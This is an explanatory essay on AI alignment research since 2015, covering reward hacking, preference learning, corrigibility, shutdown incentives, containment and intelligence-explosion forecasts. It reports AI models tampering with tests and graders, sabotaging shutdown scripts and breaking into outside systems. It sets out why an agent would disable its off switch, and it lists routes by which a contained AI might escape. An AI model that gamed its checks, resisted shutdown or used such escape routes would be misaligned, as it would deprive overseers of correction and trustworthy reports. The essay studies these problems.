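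Training can teach a model to tamper with its tests without anyone intending it. For example, a model might earn a point whenever its code passes a set of tests. Suppose tampering succeeds 50 per cent of the time, while honest work passes 90 per cent of the time on easy tasks and 5 per cent on hard ones. Training would then mostly strengthen honest work on the easy tasks and tampering on the hard ones.

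METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes such behaviour in o3, a model from OpenAI. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The program o3 wrote searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled the timing check so that the program seemed to take almost no time. In a programming-contest task, o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always reported success. This is very close to what the drafters had predicted, except that o3 earned no reward for its score, because it was being tested and not trained. According to METR, o3 learned to cheat in training and continued to do so in the tests.

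The rate of cheating varied a great deal. It was 0.7 per cent of runs on one set of tasks, and more than 43 times as high on another, where o3 could read the whole scoring program. METR also tried adding instructions to the prompt for one task and ran each version 20 times. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report for MIRI, reprints the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

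| Instruction added | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 16 of 20 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 of 20 |
| Do not cheat | 16 of 20 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 of 20 |
| The result will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 14 of 20 |

With so few runs, the differences may be chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the cheating. o3 had not always misunderstood the request. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics chip fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time, though on some other tasks it reliably defended what it had done. The drafters had expected the hard part to be getting human preferences into a machine. On ordinary programming tasks, language models now have a fair idea of what people want, and making them act on it is harder.

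By 2026 cheating by AI models had become common enough to spoil measurements. METR (2026) tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither number robust.

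Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave models from several companies 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects. Gui blocked the network and removed all later versions of the code, so there was no answer to find, but nearly every model looked for one. They typically began honestly, got stuck, and then searched the project's history for the future fix. Some went on to search its raw storage and then the rest of the disk. Attempts were rare on easy problems, as the arithmetic above would suggest. Gui's definition of cheating is broad. It treats listing the installed software as severe cheating, though an honest engineer might do that. The totals are therefore probably too high, but it is hard to find an innocent reason for digging up deleted commits.

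The drafters expected manipulation to appear as systems became "very capable and general". The evidence for that is mixed. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model attempted to cheat in the institute's cybersecurity tests, but with no clear trend by capability. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found reward hacking rates from zero, for two Claude models, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained almost entirely by reinforcement learning. How a model is trained seems to matter at least as much as how capable it is.

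Capability affects how much damage a cheating model can do. When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one model ran code on an outside server to try to get into the institute's own systems. According to Rogero, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and tests, in July 2026, apparently to cheat on a test.

None of these cases shows whether a model is pursuing the reward or just repeating tricks that once worked. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, taught o3 different assumptions about what its users, its developers and the grading program preferred. They then tested what it did when people's instructions conflicted with the grader. Rogero reports that o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. This supports the drafters' worry better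 than a count of cheating attempts does, because o3 was acting on what it had been taught about the grader.

Penalising a model in training when a monitor catches it cheating could backfire, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR suggests instead using the monitor to find loopholes and then closing them, though this works only for loopholes somebody can recognise.

### Learning goals from behaviour

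The drafters' most developed alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998. It looks for the reward that would explain someone's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The drafters thought it "may offer a viable approach".

The method needs an assumption about how well people pursue what they want. Imagine that a robot watches Anna take cake instead of fruit in a canteen:

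| How Anna chooses | What she wants | What she takes | What a helpful robot should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| She picks what she wants most | Cake | Cake | Cake |
| She gives in to whatever is sweetest | Fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| She takes whatever is nearest | Either | Cake | Either |
| She picks what she wants least | Fruit | Cake | Fruit |

Every row explains the choice. The robot could test the third row by moving the cake further away, but a slightly more complicated explanation based on Anna's mistakes could replace that row.

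Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is a general problem. They model a person as a reward function and a "planner" that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. This is true even if the robot can already predict everything the person will do, so more observation does not help. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, there is some possible set of human wants for which it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

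When several explanations fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that this does not help either. "Anna picks the best option and wants cake" is about as short as "Anna picks the worst option and wants to avoid cake". An explanation in which Anna wants nothing and simply does what she does is among the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer, because it has to describe all her particular biases. In support, they point out that people from different cultures disagree about what counts as rational.

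People guess each other's wishes every day, so the problem cannot be hopeless. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people do this by sharing assumptions about what others are likely to want and which choices count as mistakes. A machine cannot learn those assumptions from observation alone, so somebody has to build them in.

A common assumption is that people choose better options more often but make random slips. If cake is worth *d* more to Anna than fruit, and β measures how careful she is, then

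P(cake) = e^(β*d*) / (1 + e^(β*d*)).

If Anna takes cake 73 per cent of the time, β*d* is about 1. She may have a mild preference and choose carefully (*d* = 1, β = 1), or a strong preference and choose carelessly (*d* = 10, β = 0.1). The formula also fails when people make the same mistake repeatedly, because the robot interprets a habit of giving in to cake as a preference for it.

### A robot that knows it does not know

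Russell worked on a version in which the person helps the robot learn. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which FLI helped fund, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell (2016), pointed out that a robot should not copy a person's reward. A robot that watches someone make coffee in the morning should learn to bring coffee, not to want some itself. They therefore defined a game in which a human and a robot both score by the human's reward. Only the human knows what that reward is, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn.

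Their example concerns office supplies. A person can make two items, and then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to this person and a staple 0.51:

| What the person makes | Value | What the robot then makes | Value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

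Making two staples would be best if the person were working alone, but it leads the robot to think that the person much prefers staples. Making one of each gives up 0.02 and gains 4.10, because it shows the robot that the two are worth nearly the same. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that the person is an expert working alone, so a robot using it will misread a person who is trying to teach.

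Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot moving around a small grid, with 500 random sets of preferences. The robot learned more from teaching than from expert performance. They acknowledged that their solution assumes the person and the robot can follow a strategy agreed in advance, which is "clearly infeasible in reality". It also needed heavy computation, which Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They no longer had to assume that the human is rational, but they still had to assume something about how people choose, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applied.

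The idea has had more influence as a way of thinking than as a method. Russell and his colleagues used the same uncertainty to explain why a robot might let people switch it off, and Russell made it the central idea of his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

### Ratings and written principles

Companies that build language models mostly used a cruder method, which two signatories of the letter helped to develop. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A program turned the answers into scores, which the robot learned to maximize. About 900 comparisons, less than an hour of one person's time, taught it to do a backflip without a hand-written reward. OpenAI later used the same approach to train ChatGPT, with people comparing the model's answers.

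The scores come from the formula for Anna's cake with β fixed at 1. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 73 per cent of the time, A scores one point more. Learning from ratings is therefore closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, and it has the same weakness. It treats the raters' mistakes as random, so the mistakes they share become part of the goal. If raters tend to choose a confident wrong answer over an honest "I'm not sure", the model learns to be confident. In the 2017 experiments, a simulated claw that was supposed to grab a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, because from there it looked to the human judge as if it had grabbed the ball.

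Automated judges also make mistakes. OpenAI trained a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT using a reward model, a program that scores answers. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. OpenAI then used some of those answers to train further models, and by April 2026 several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, as Rogero recounts.

Anthropic added written principles in 2022. Its model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to these principles, then compares pairs of answers, a job people had done before. Applying such principles takes common sense, much as applying the law does, and a language model has learned a good deal of it from human writing. The drafters did not foresee this partial solution to the problem they described. The survey raised the question of who should decide whose values count. In practice, the companies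 decide, by writing the principles and hiring the raters.

Teaching a model principles does not reliably keep it following them when later training rewards something else. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow assigned rules or to hold certain values. They then trained the models on programming tasks that a model could pass by cheating. They measured cheating with tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. The earlier training did not prevent it. Larger models may do better, but the finding fits METR's suggestion that its tests are more like the settings in which models train for high scores than those in which they learn to follow instructions.

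### Concepts in new situations

The drafters asked how a machine's version of a human concept would carry over to "radically new contexts", and noted that researchers had done little work on this. The problem is difficult because examples rarely identify a single concept. If each of 1,000 pictures of a contented person also shows a smile, the pictures fit "contented" and "smiling" equally well. The designers find out which concept the machine has learned only when one applies without the other, for instance when the machine finds a way to make people smile without making them contented.

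John Zech and colleagues reported in 2018 that a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned partly to recognise which hospital an image came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on images from hospitals it had not seen. This is more simply described as learning the wrong concept from examples that fitted both it and the right one, though Rogero counts it as reward hacking.

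A concept can also fail because the world turns out to differ from what people assumed. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* describes an AI whose goal is to send as many souls as possible to heaven. It encourages people to be compassionate and go to church, then concludes from its study of the brain that souls do not exist. Its goal now refers to nothing, and it is not obvious what the AI should do. The survey warns that the concept of a "meaningful" life might fail in the same way. It also notes that nobody can fully test a superintelligence's ethics beforehand, because a superintelligence will have options that the systems used for testing lack.

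Researchers can now measure how far behaviour learned on one task spreads to others. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), they trained several small models on number puzzles that allowed cheating, then gave them a standard programming test. The share of cheating solutions on that test rose from 4 to 41 per cent in one model and from 3 to 38 per cent in another.

Bad behaviour learned in training can spread well beyond cheating. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. It then gave harmful or hostile answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that AIs should rule over people. The effect disappeared when the examples said that the user wanted insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something closer to "be malicious" than "write bad code". Anthropic found that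 a model that learned to cheat in training also became more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Training on human ratings removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic's best remedy was "inoculation prompting", in which trainers tell the model that cheating is allowed. The model still cheats, but it learns that it is following instructions, and the bad behaviour spreads much less. Rogero notes that nobody understands very well why this works, and that later research has found gaps in the method. So language models pick up broad concepts of the kind the drafters had in mind, but their developers usually discover which ones after training.

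### Gaps in the theory of reasoning

The drafters also wanted better foundations. The standard theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, ignores several facts about any real machine:

| Topic | What the standard theory assumes | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded reasoning | The agent can compare every option | A chess player with two minutes left must also decide how long to think |
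| Embedded agents | The agent is outside the world it studies | A computer cannot store a complete model of a world that includes that computer |
| Correlated agents | Other agents choose independently | Two copies of a program will make the same choice |
| Logical uncertainty | The agent knows everything that follows from what it knows | Arithmetic fixes every digit of pi, but nobody knows most of them |

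The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the problem with copies. Suppose two programs each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Defecting earns more whatever the other program does, so an agent that considers only what its own choice causes will defect. If the other program is an exact copy, it defects too, and each gets 1 instead of 3. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" raised this as a theoretical problem, but it is now a practical one because companies run many copies of the same model at once.

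### Can a machine trust its successor?

The most distinctive question about verification was whether anyone could verify a system that rewrites itself, possibly many times. The survey called it plausible that a machine with good goals would want its successor to share them, just as most people would refuse an operation that made them cleverer but made them want to hurt their families. But it asked whether this was true in general. Mathematical logic presents an obstacle for machines that rely on proof.

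Let *T* be the rules of proof that a machine uses, and suppose it acts only when *T* proves that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that works by the same rule but is better at finding proofs. It cannot check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will find proofs that it could not. So it needs a general guarantee that, for any statement *P*, if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that *T* can give this guarantee only for statements it can already prove. The argument goes like this:

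1. Assume that *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*".
2. Kurt Gödel had found a way to write sentences that refer to themselves. Let *S* be the sentence "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*".
3. If *T* proves *S*, it can also confirm that it has proved *S*. These two facts together give *P*, so a proof of *S* leads to a proof of *P*.
4. *T* can follow step 3 itself, so it proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *T* proves *P*".
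5. Combining this with step 1, *T* proves "if *T* proves *S*, then *P*". But that sentence is *S*, so *T* has proved *S*.
6. By step 3, *T* therefore proves *P*.

Since *P* can be any statement, if *T* could prove that everything it proves is true, it would also prove that 0 = 1, and its proofs would be worthless. Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency is the special case where *P* is "0 = 1".

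The machine could give its successor weaker rules, which it can prove sound in *T*. But the successor would have to give its own successor weaker rules still, and after enough generations there would be little left to reason with. Letting the machine trust its successors causes a different problem, the "procrastination paradox". A machine that has to press a button some day reasons that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. The drafters wrote that it was "not yet clear" whether researchers could overcome the obstacle.

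The most important response came from MIRI. *Logical Induction* (2016) replaces proof with probability, describing a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the program as a stock market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the program's probability is the price. The prices are good if no trader using a reasonably fast method can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

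For example, traders might buy and sell shares that each pay $1 if a particular digit of pi is a 7, for ever more distant digits. If the price stayed at 20 cents, a trader could sell one share for each digit. About one in ten would pay out, so the trader would make an average of 10 cents per digit indefinitely. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, which matches the sensible probability of 10% for a digit that nobody has calculated. Many other good properties follow from the same rule. The program learns accurate probabilities for its own beliefs and comes to trust its own reasoning, without the paradoxes that arise from requiring certainty.

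Logical induction solved much of the problem of logical uncertainty in principle, but it isn't a practical method. Andrew Critch, one of its inventors, and David Krueger noted in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computing a task needs. Its guarantees also hold only in the long run, so they are little help to someone who needs an answer soon.

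The programme then shrank. MIRI announced at the end of 2020 that the newer line of research it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed. In 2024 it turned mainly to persuading governments and the public to halt the development of superintelligence, and its remaining researchers on the foundations of reasoning left. The main reason was probably that the theory was about machines with explicit goals that act on proofs, while the most capable systems turned out to be trained networks that do not work this way. A company that wants a better model trains a new network, often with help from the old one, and tests it. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, but tests do not give the guarantee that the drafters hoped proofs would provide.

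## How was control of very capable systems to be kept?

People need to be able to stop or change a very capable system once it is running, because its goals may turn out to be wrong. In the near-term half of their research agenda, Russell and colleagues mostly treated control as handing tasks smoothly between people and machines. In the long-term half, they considered a system that might work against its operator.

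### Why a coffee robot would guard its off switch

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" takes from Omohundro and Bostrom the argument that a system choosing the actions that best complete its task will avoid anything that would stop it from working on that task, including being switched off or given another job. The paper calls avoiding such interruptions a "natural subgoal".

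Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a coffee, and there is a 5 per cent chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 9.5 points. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 0.1 points, its expected score is 9.9, so it disables the switch. As Russell later put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," which gives the robot a reason to do this even if it has no fear of death.

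Money, information and freedom of action help with almost any task, so the robot has a similar reason to collect them. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals converge on the same intermediate ones. An agent also has a reason to keep its present goal. If the robot learns that its designers meant to give it a different goal, it will still judge a change of goal by how much coffee it would deliver afterwards. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) points out that such an agent may gain by deceiving its designers.

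Some scientists think these fears come from treating machines as if they were people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) cites LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell for this view. LeCun has argued that evolution gave people the urge to survive and dominate, and that machines need not have such urges. His argument does not rebut the coffee example, because the robot there has no urges and only compares 9.5 with 9.9.

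LeCun made a better objection in a public debate with Russell in 2019. He argued that the robot has nothing left to protect once it has delivered the coffee, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. Soares and colleagues had already questioned such safeguards. For example, a penalty for deceiving the programmers gives a capable agent a reason to look for ways of influencing them that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Their argument hardly applies to a robot too simple to search for loopholes, but the long-term half of the agenda concerned much more capable systems.

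### What the theorems prove

Turner and colleagues studied ideal agents. They modelled the world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move the agent between states. For any set of rewards, they considered every way of shuffling those rewards among the states and asked what the best behaviour would be for each.

A hypothetical robot can end up permanently in any of ten states, one of which is "switched off", and each state has a different reward. If the rewards are shuffled at random, "switched off" has a one-in-ten chance of getting the highest. Otherwise, a robot that maximises its average reward over an endless future will avoid being switched off.

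Power here means how well an agent can do, on average, across many possible goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can stay in the better of two states gets 2/3. Keeping options open therefore tends to give an agent more power, and for most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states, it is also the best thing to do.

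The proofs rest on several assumptions:

- The world has finitely many states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent behaves optimally.
- For the result about shutdown, the agent cares only about its long-run average reward.
- "Most" goals means most shuffles, with each shuffle counting equally.

The last assumption, that rewards are chosen at random, matters most when people apply the theorems to real machines, because designers do not choose rewards that way. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that they do not yet know when seeking power would mean taking it from people. The theorems show that a carelessly chosen goal will probably reward avoiding shutdown, but they do not give the probability that a carefully chosen goal will.

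*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and extends the results to a wide range of decision-makers whose aims can be redirected by changing their settings. For trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that the theory still predicts power-seeking only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". Turner argued in an essay the same year that training generally doesn't make systems pursue reward. OpenAI's o3 often favoured the grading program over the people giving it instructions, which is some evidence that training can have this effect.

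### Paying an agent to shut down

The drafters wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist correction. They cited *Corrigibility*, which Soares and colleagues presented at an AAAI workshop two weeks after FLI released the letter. *Corrigibility* studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should do its job until somebody presses the button, and then shut down. It should neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and any machines it builds should obey the button too.

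The obvious method is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose a warehouse agent expects 100 points from a day's work, with a 20 per cent chance that somebody presses its shutdown button. By giving up 2 points of work, it can either lock the control room so that nobody can press the button, or stage a false alarm that raises the chance to 90 per cent. It gains by locking the room if the reward is too small, and by staging the alarm if the reward is too large.

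| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Lock the control room | Stage a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **90** | 98 | 54.8 |
| 100 | **100** | 98 | 99.8 |
| 150 | **110** | 98 | 144.8 |

The agent locks the door if the reward is 50 and stages the alarm if it is 150. It behaves well only when the reward matches what it expects to earn by working. This expected amount changes all the time, so 100 points would be too little if a big order came in at noon.

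Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested a way round this. He imagined someone guarding an AI with a finger on a detonator, and asked how to make the AI indifferent to the explosion, so that it had no reason to seize the detonator. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives compensation whenever somebody presses the button:

compensation = (what it expects if nobody presses) − (what it expects from the shutdown).

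The agent now expects the same total score whether or not anybody presses the button, so it will not give up any points to change the odds of a press. It still shuts down when somebody presses the button, because by then the compensation is fixed and it can only improve its shutdown score.

Unfortunately, the agent will not give up a hundredth of a point to keep the switch working either. Suppose it writes the software for heavy machinery, and adding a stop command would take 1 point of effort. The designers have set a penalty of 1,000 points if somebody presses the switch and the machines keep moving.

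| | Total if nobody presses | Shutdown score if somebody presses | Compensation | Total if somebody presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a stop command | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Without one | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The compensation cancels the penalty, so the agent leaves out the stop command. A penalty of a million points would make no difference.

Compensation also encourages a strange kind of gambling. Suppose the agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Its compensation depends on what it would expect if the button were not pressed, and the button now stays unpressed only after heads. The agent therefore expects 10 points either way, so it builds the arm.

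Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still wide open. They added that even defining shutdown is hard. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped immediately, but if it has to make the site safe first, parts of it must keep running for days.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes building an agent that wants to be shut down. If such an agent escaped human control, it would switch itself off, and its designers would learn that it had become dangerous. Soares and colleagues had pointed out that an agent that cannot reach its own shutdown button may do harm so that people will press it. The proposal's defenders think this problem is not so serious, but it would matter most for an agent capable enough to know what would frighten people into shutting it down.

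### The off-switch game

Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley took a different approach, giving the robot a reason to value its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

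Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20:

| The robot's choice | If the action is worth +10 | If it is worth −20 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

Letting the person decide is best, because the person allows the action when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. The robot would give up as much as 6 points to keep the switch working, whereas the compensated agent would give up nothing. The gain comes from the person knowing whether the action is good. If lightning threw the switch 40 per cent of the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would be worth 0.6 × −2 = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell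 and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse than the alternatives if the person chooses rationally, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

The result fails if the robot is certain and the person sometimes makes mistakes. A robot that is sure the action is worth 10, and thinks the person will press the switch wrongly 5 per cent of the time, expects 9.5 from waiting and 10 from acting, so it acts without waiting, like the robot with the coffee.

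An uncertain robot will also override a person who makes too many mistakes. Let *e* be the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. In the example above, letting the person decide is worth 6 − 14*e*, which stays above zero until *e* reaches about 43 per cent. If the robot instead gives the good outcome a 95 per cent chance, it values acting at 8.5 and waiting at 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so it stops deferring when *e* passes about 10 per cent. People would sometimes want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But a robot would also override an adult whose judgement it wrongly rated as no better than a toddler's.

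*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) gives the general solution for any beliefs the robot might have and any pattern of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, find that if people reason imperfectly, the robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about what they want. They also extend the game to options that a person cannot rank.

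Designers cannot make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want is useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that if the robot can learn the person's wishes some other way, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know, and decide for itself.

Soares and colleagues had objected that a robot is uncertain only about the questions its designers left open, so its uncertainty does not correct a mistake in what they treated as settled. Suppose designers build a robot to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it unsure what satisfies them. It may compare opiates with stimulants, but it will not doubt that inner satisfaction is the right goal, and it will resist people who try to switch it off to stop it drugging them. In the off-switch game, control therefore still depends partly on learning human preferences, which Armstrong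 and Mindermann had shown requires assumptions that observation cannot test.

### Missing preferences and written rules

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed giving an agent incomplete preferences. Someone choosing between careers in law and music may prefer neither, and may still prefer neither if the law career paid an extra £100 a year. Thornley's agent would similarly have no preference between runs of different lengths, such as a short run that earns 5 points and a long one that earns 8. Among runs of the same length, it would prefer more points.

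Suppose the agent loses 1 point by disabling the switch. It would then earn 4 instead of 5 in a short run and 7 instead of 8 in a long one, so it leaves the switch alone because it does worse at either length. In 2024 Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in small grid worlds to choose this way by reducing the reward each time an agent picked the same length again. For the same reason, however, the agent won't give up a point to repair a broken switch unless its designers reward repairs separately.

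Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for the company's own models on 14 September 2026. The draft bars the models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). The 37-page document will guide development from 2027 (Revell 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

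A written rule suits language models better than a compensation formula, because nobody gives them an explicit utility function to adjust. But the models do not always follow such rules. In 2025 the non-profit Palisade Research found that o3 sabotaged a shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Palisade suspected that training had rewarded o3 more for getting round obstacles than for following instructions. If so, the rule will work only if Microsoft's training rewards stopping as reliably as it rewards finishing a task.

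### Limited goals

If open-ended goals cause the trouble, designers could give systems modest ones. Bostrom called goals "domestic" if they limit how far an agent's plans can affect the world. Such goals are hard to specify because designers have to limit the agent's effort as well as its product. An agent that has to make exactly 100 paperclips can always become slightly surer that it has made 100 by counting them again, and it might build better cameras to do so.

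*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* suggested making an untrusted system impatient. Suppose an agent loses 10 points now by taking over a factory and gains 1,000 points in ten years. If each year of delay reduces a reward by 5 per cent, the future gain is worth about 599 points today, and the agent takes the factory. If each year halves the reward, the gain is worth slightly less than 1 point, and it doesn't. The shutdown theorem assumes that agents care about the distant future as much as the present, so it doesn't cover impatient ones. An impatient agent would also give almost no weight to harm that takes ten years to appear, which makes it unsuitable for managing nuclear waste.

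The research priorities document also raised a concern about "stabilization", in which an agent gradually changes its surroundings to suit itself. A cook does this by always putting the knives back in the same drawer, and a warehouse robot does it by getting the floor repainted so that it can see the lines. In an extreme case, the surroundings that best suit a machine might be ones without people. The document proposed studying when stabilization becomes an agent's best strategy, and running experiments on simple systems.

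### Containers

If researchers could not make a system's goals safe, they might still confine it. The agenda mentions "containers" only briefly, but the survey has several pages on how an AI might get out:

| Way out | What the survey suggested |
|---|---|
| Software flaws | Build open-source "boxes" and pay friendly hackers to break them |
| Text on a screen | Check whether hidden characters in a log file could hide information from the person reading it |
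| The operator | Repeat experiments in which a person plays the AI and tries to talk their way out, and require two people for critical decisions |
| The hardware | Block radio waves, vibrations and changes in power use that software could turn into signals |

It also suggested tripwires that would shut the system down if it used memory in unexpected ways or rewrote too much of its own code. A container had to be convenient as well, since AI developers would not use one that slowed them down.

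Containment is difficult because people build AI systems to use them. A system with bad goals could behave well until its owners trusted it enough to release it, so the survey concluded that inspecting its reasoning might matter even more than containing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) shows that ordinary mistakes can also make containment fail. Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

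### An intelligence explosion

All these methods give people less protection if a system improves faster than they can study it. The drafters mostly quoted others on this possibility, including the sceptical AAAI panel of 2008–09. The survey was more specific, asking how an AI might improve itself other than by rewriting its software, for instance by earning money or by seizing or manufacturing computers. It proposed comparisons with the evolution of the human brain and the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It also asked how much adding researchers advances a field compared with giving it more time, and suggested the long record of mathematics as evidence.

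The answer matters because it decides whether improvement speeds up or slows down. Imagine that AI systems do all AI research, and that their first doubling in research speed takes 12 months. Each later doubling is harder but has faster researchers working on it:

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
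| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, the doublings come so quickly that they never take more than four years in total, however many there are. Some physical limit would stop this in practice, but perhaps not before the systems were far more capable than their makers. In the bottom row, progress becomes very slow even though machines do all the work.

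AI systems now do much more of the research than the panel of 2008–09 would have expected, though not yet all of it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

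A rise from 23 to 46 per cent does not double the speed of research. Even if AI did 46 per cent of all the work instantly, the remaining 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would speed up by at most 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.9 times. The tasks that AI does badly will limit the speed of research until AI can do them too, and some experiments will be slow whoever runs them.

Some forecasters expect AI to manage the remaining tasks soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", unanimously forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The forecasts rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one company's research, so an error in that estimate would affect all of them. The forecasting group Sentinel moved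 its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026).

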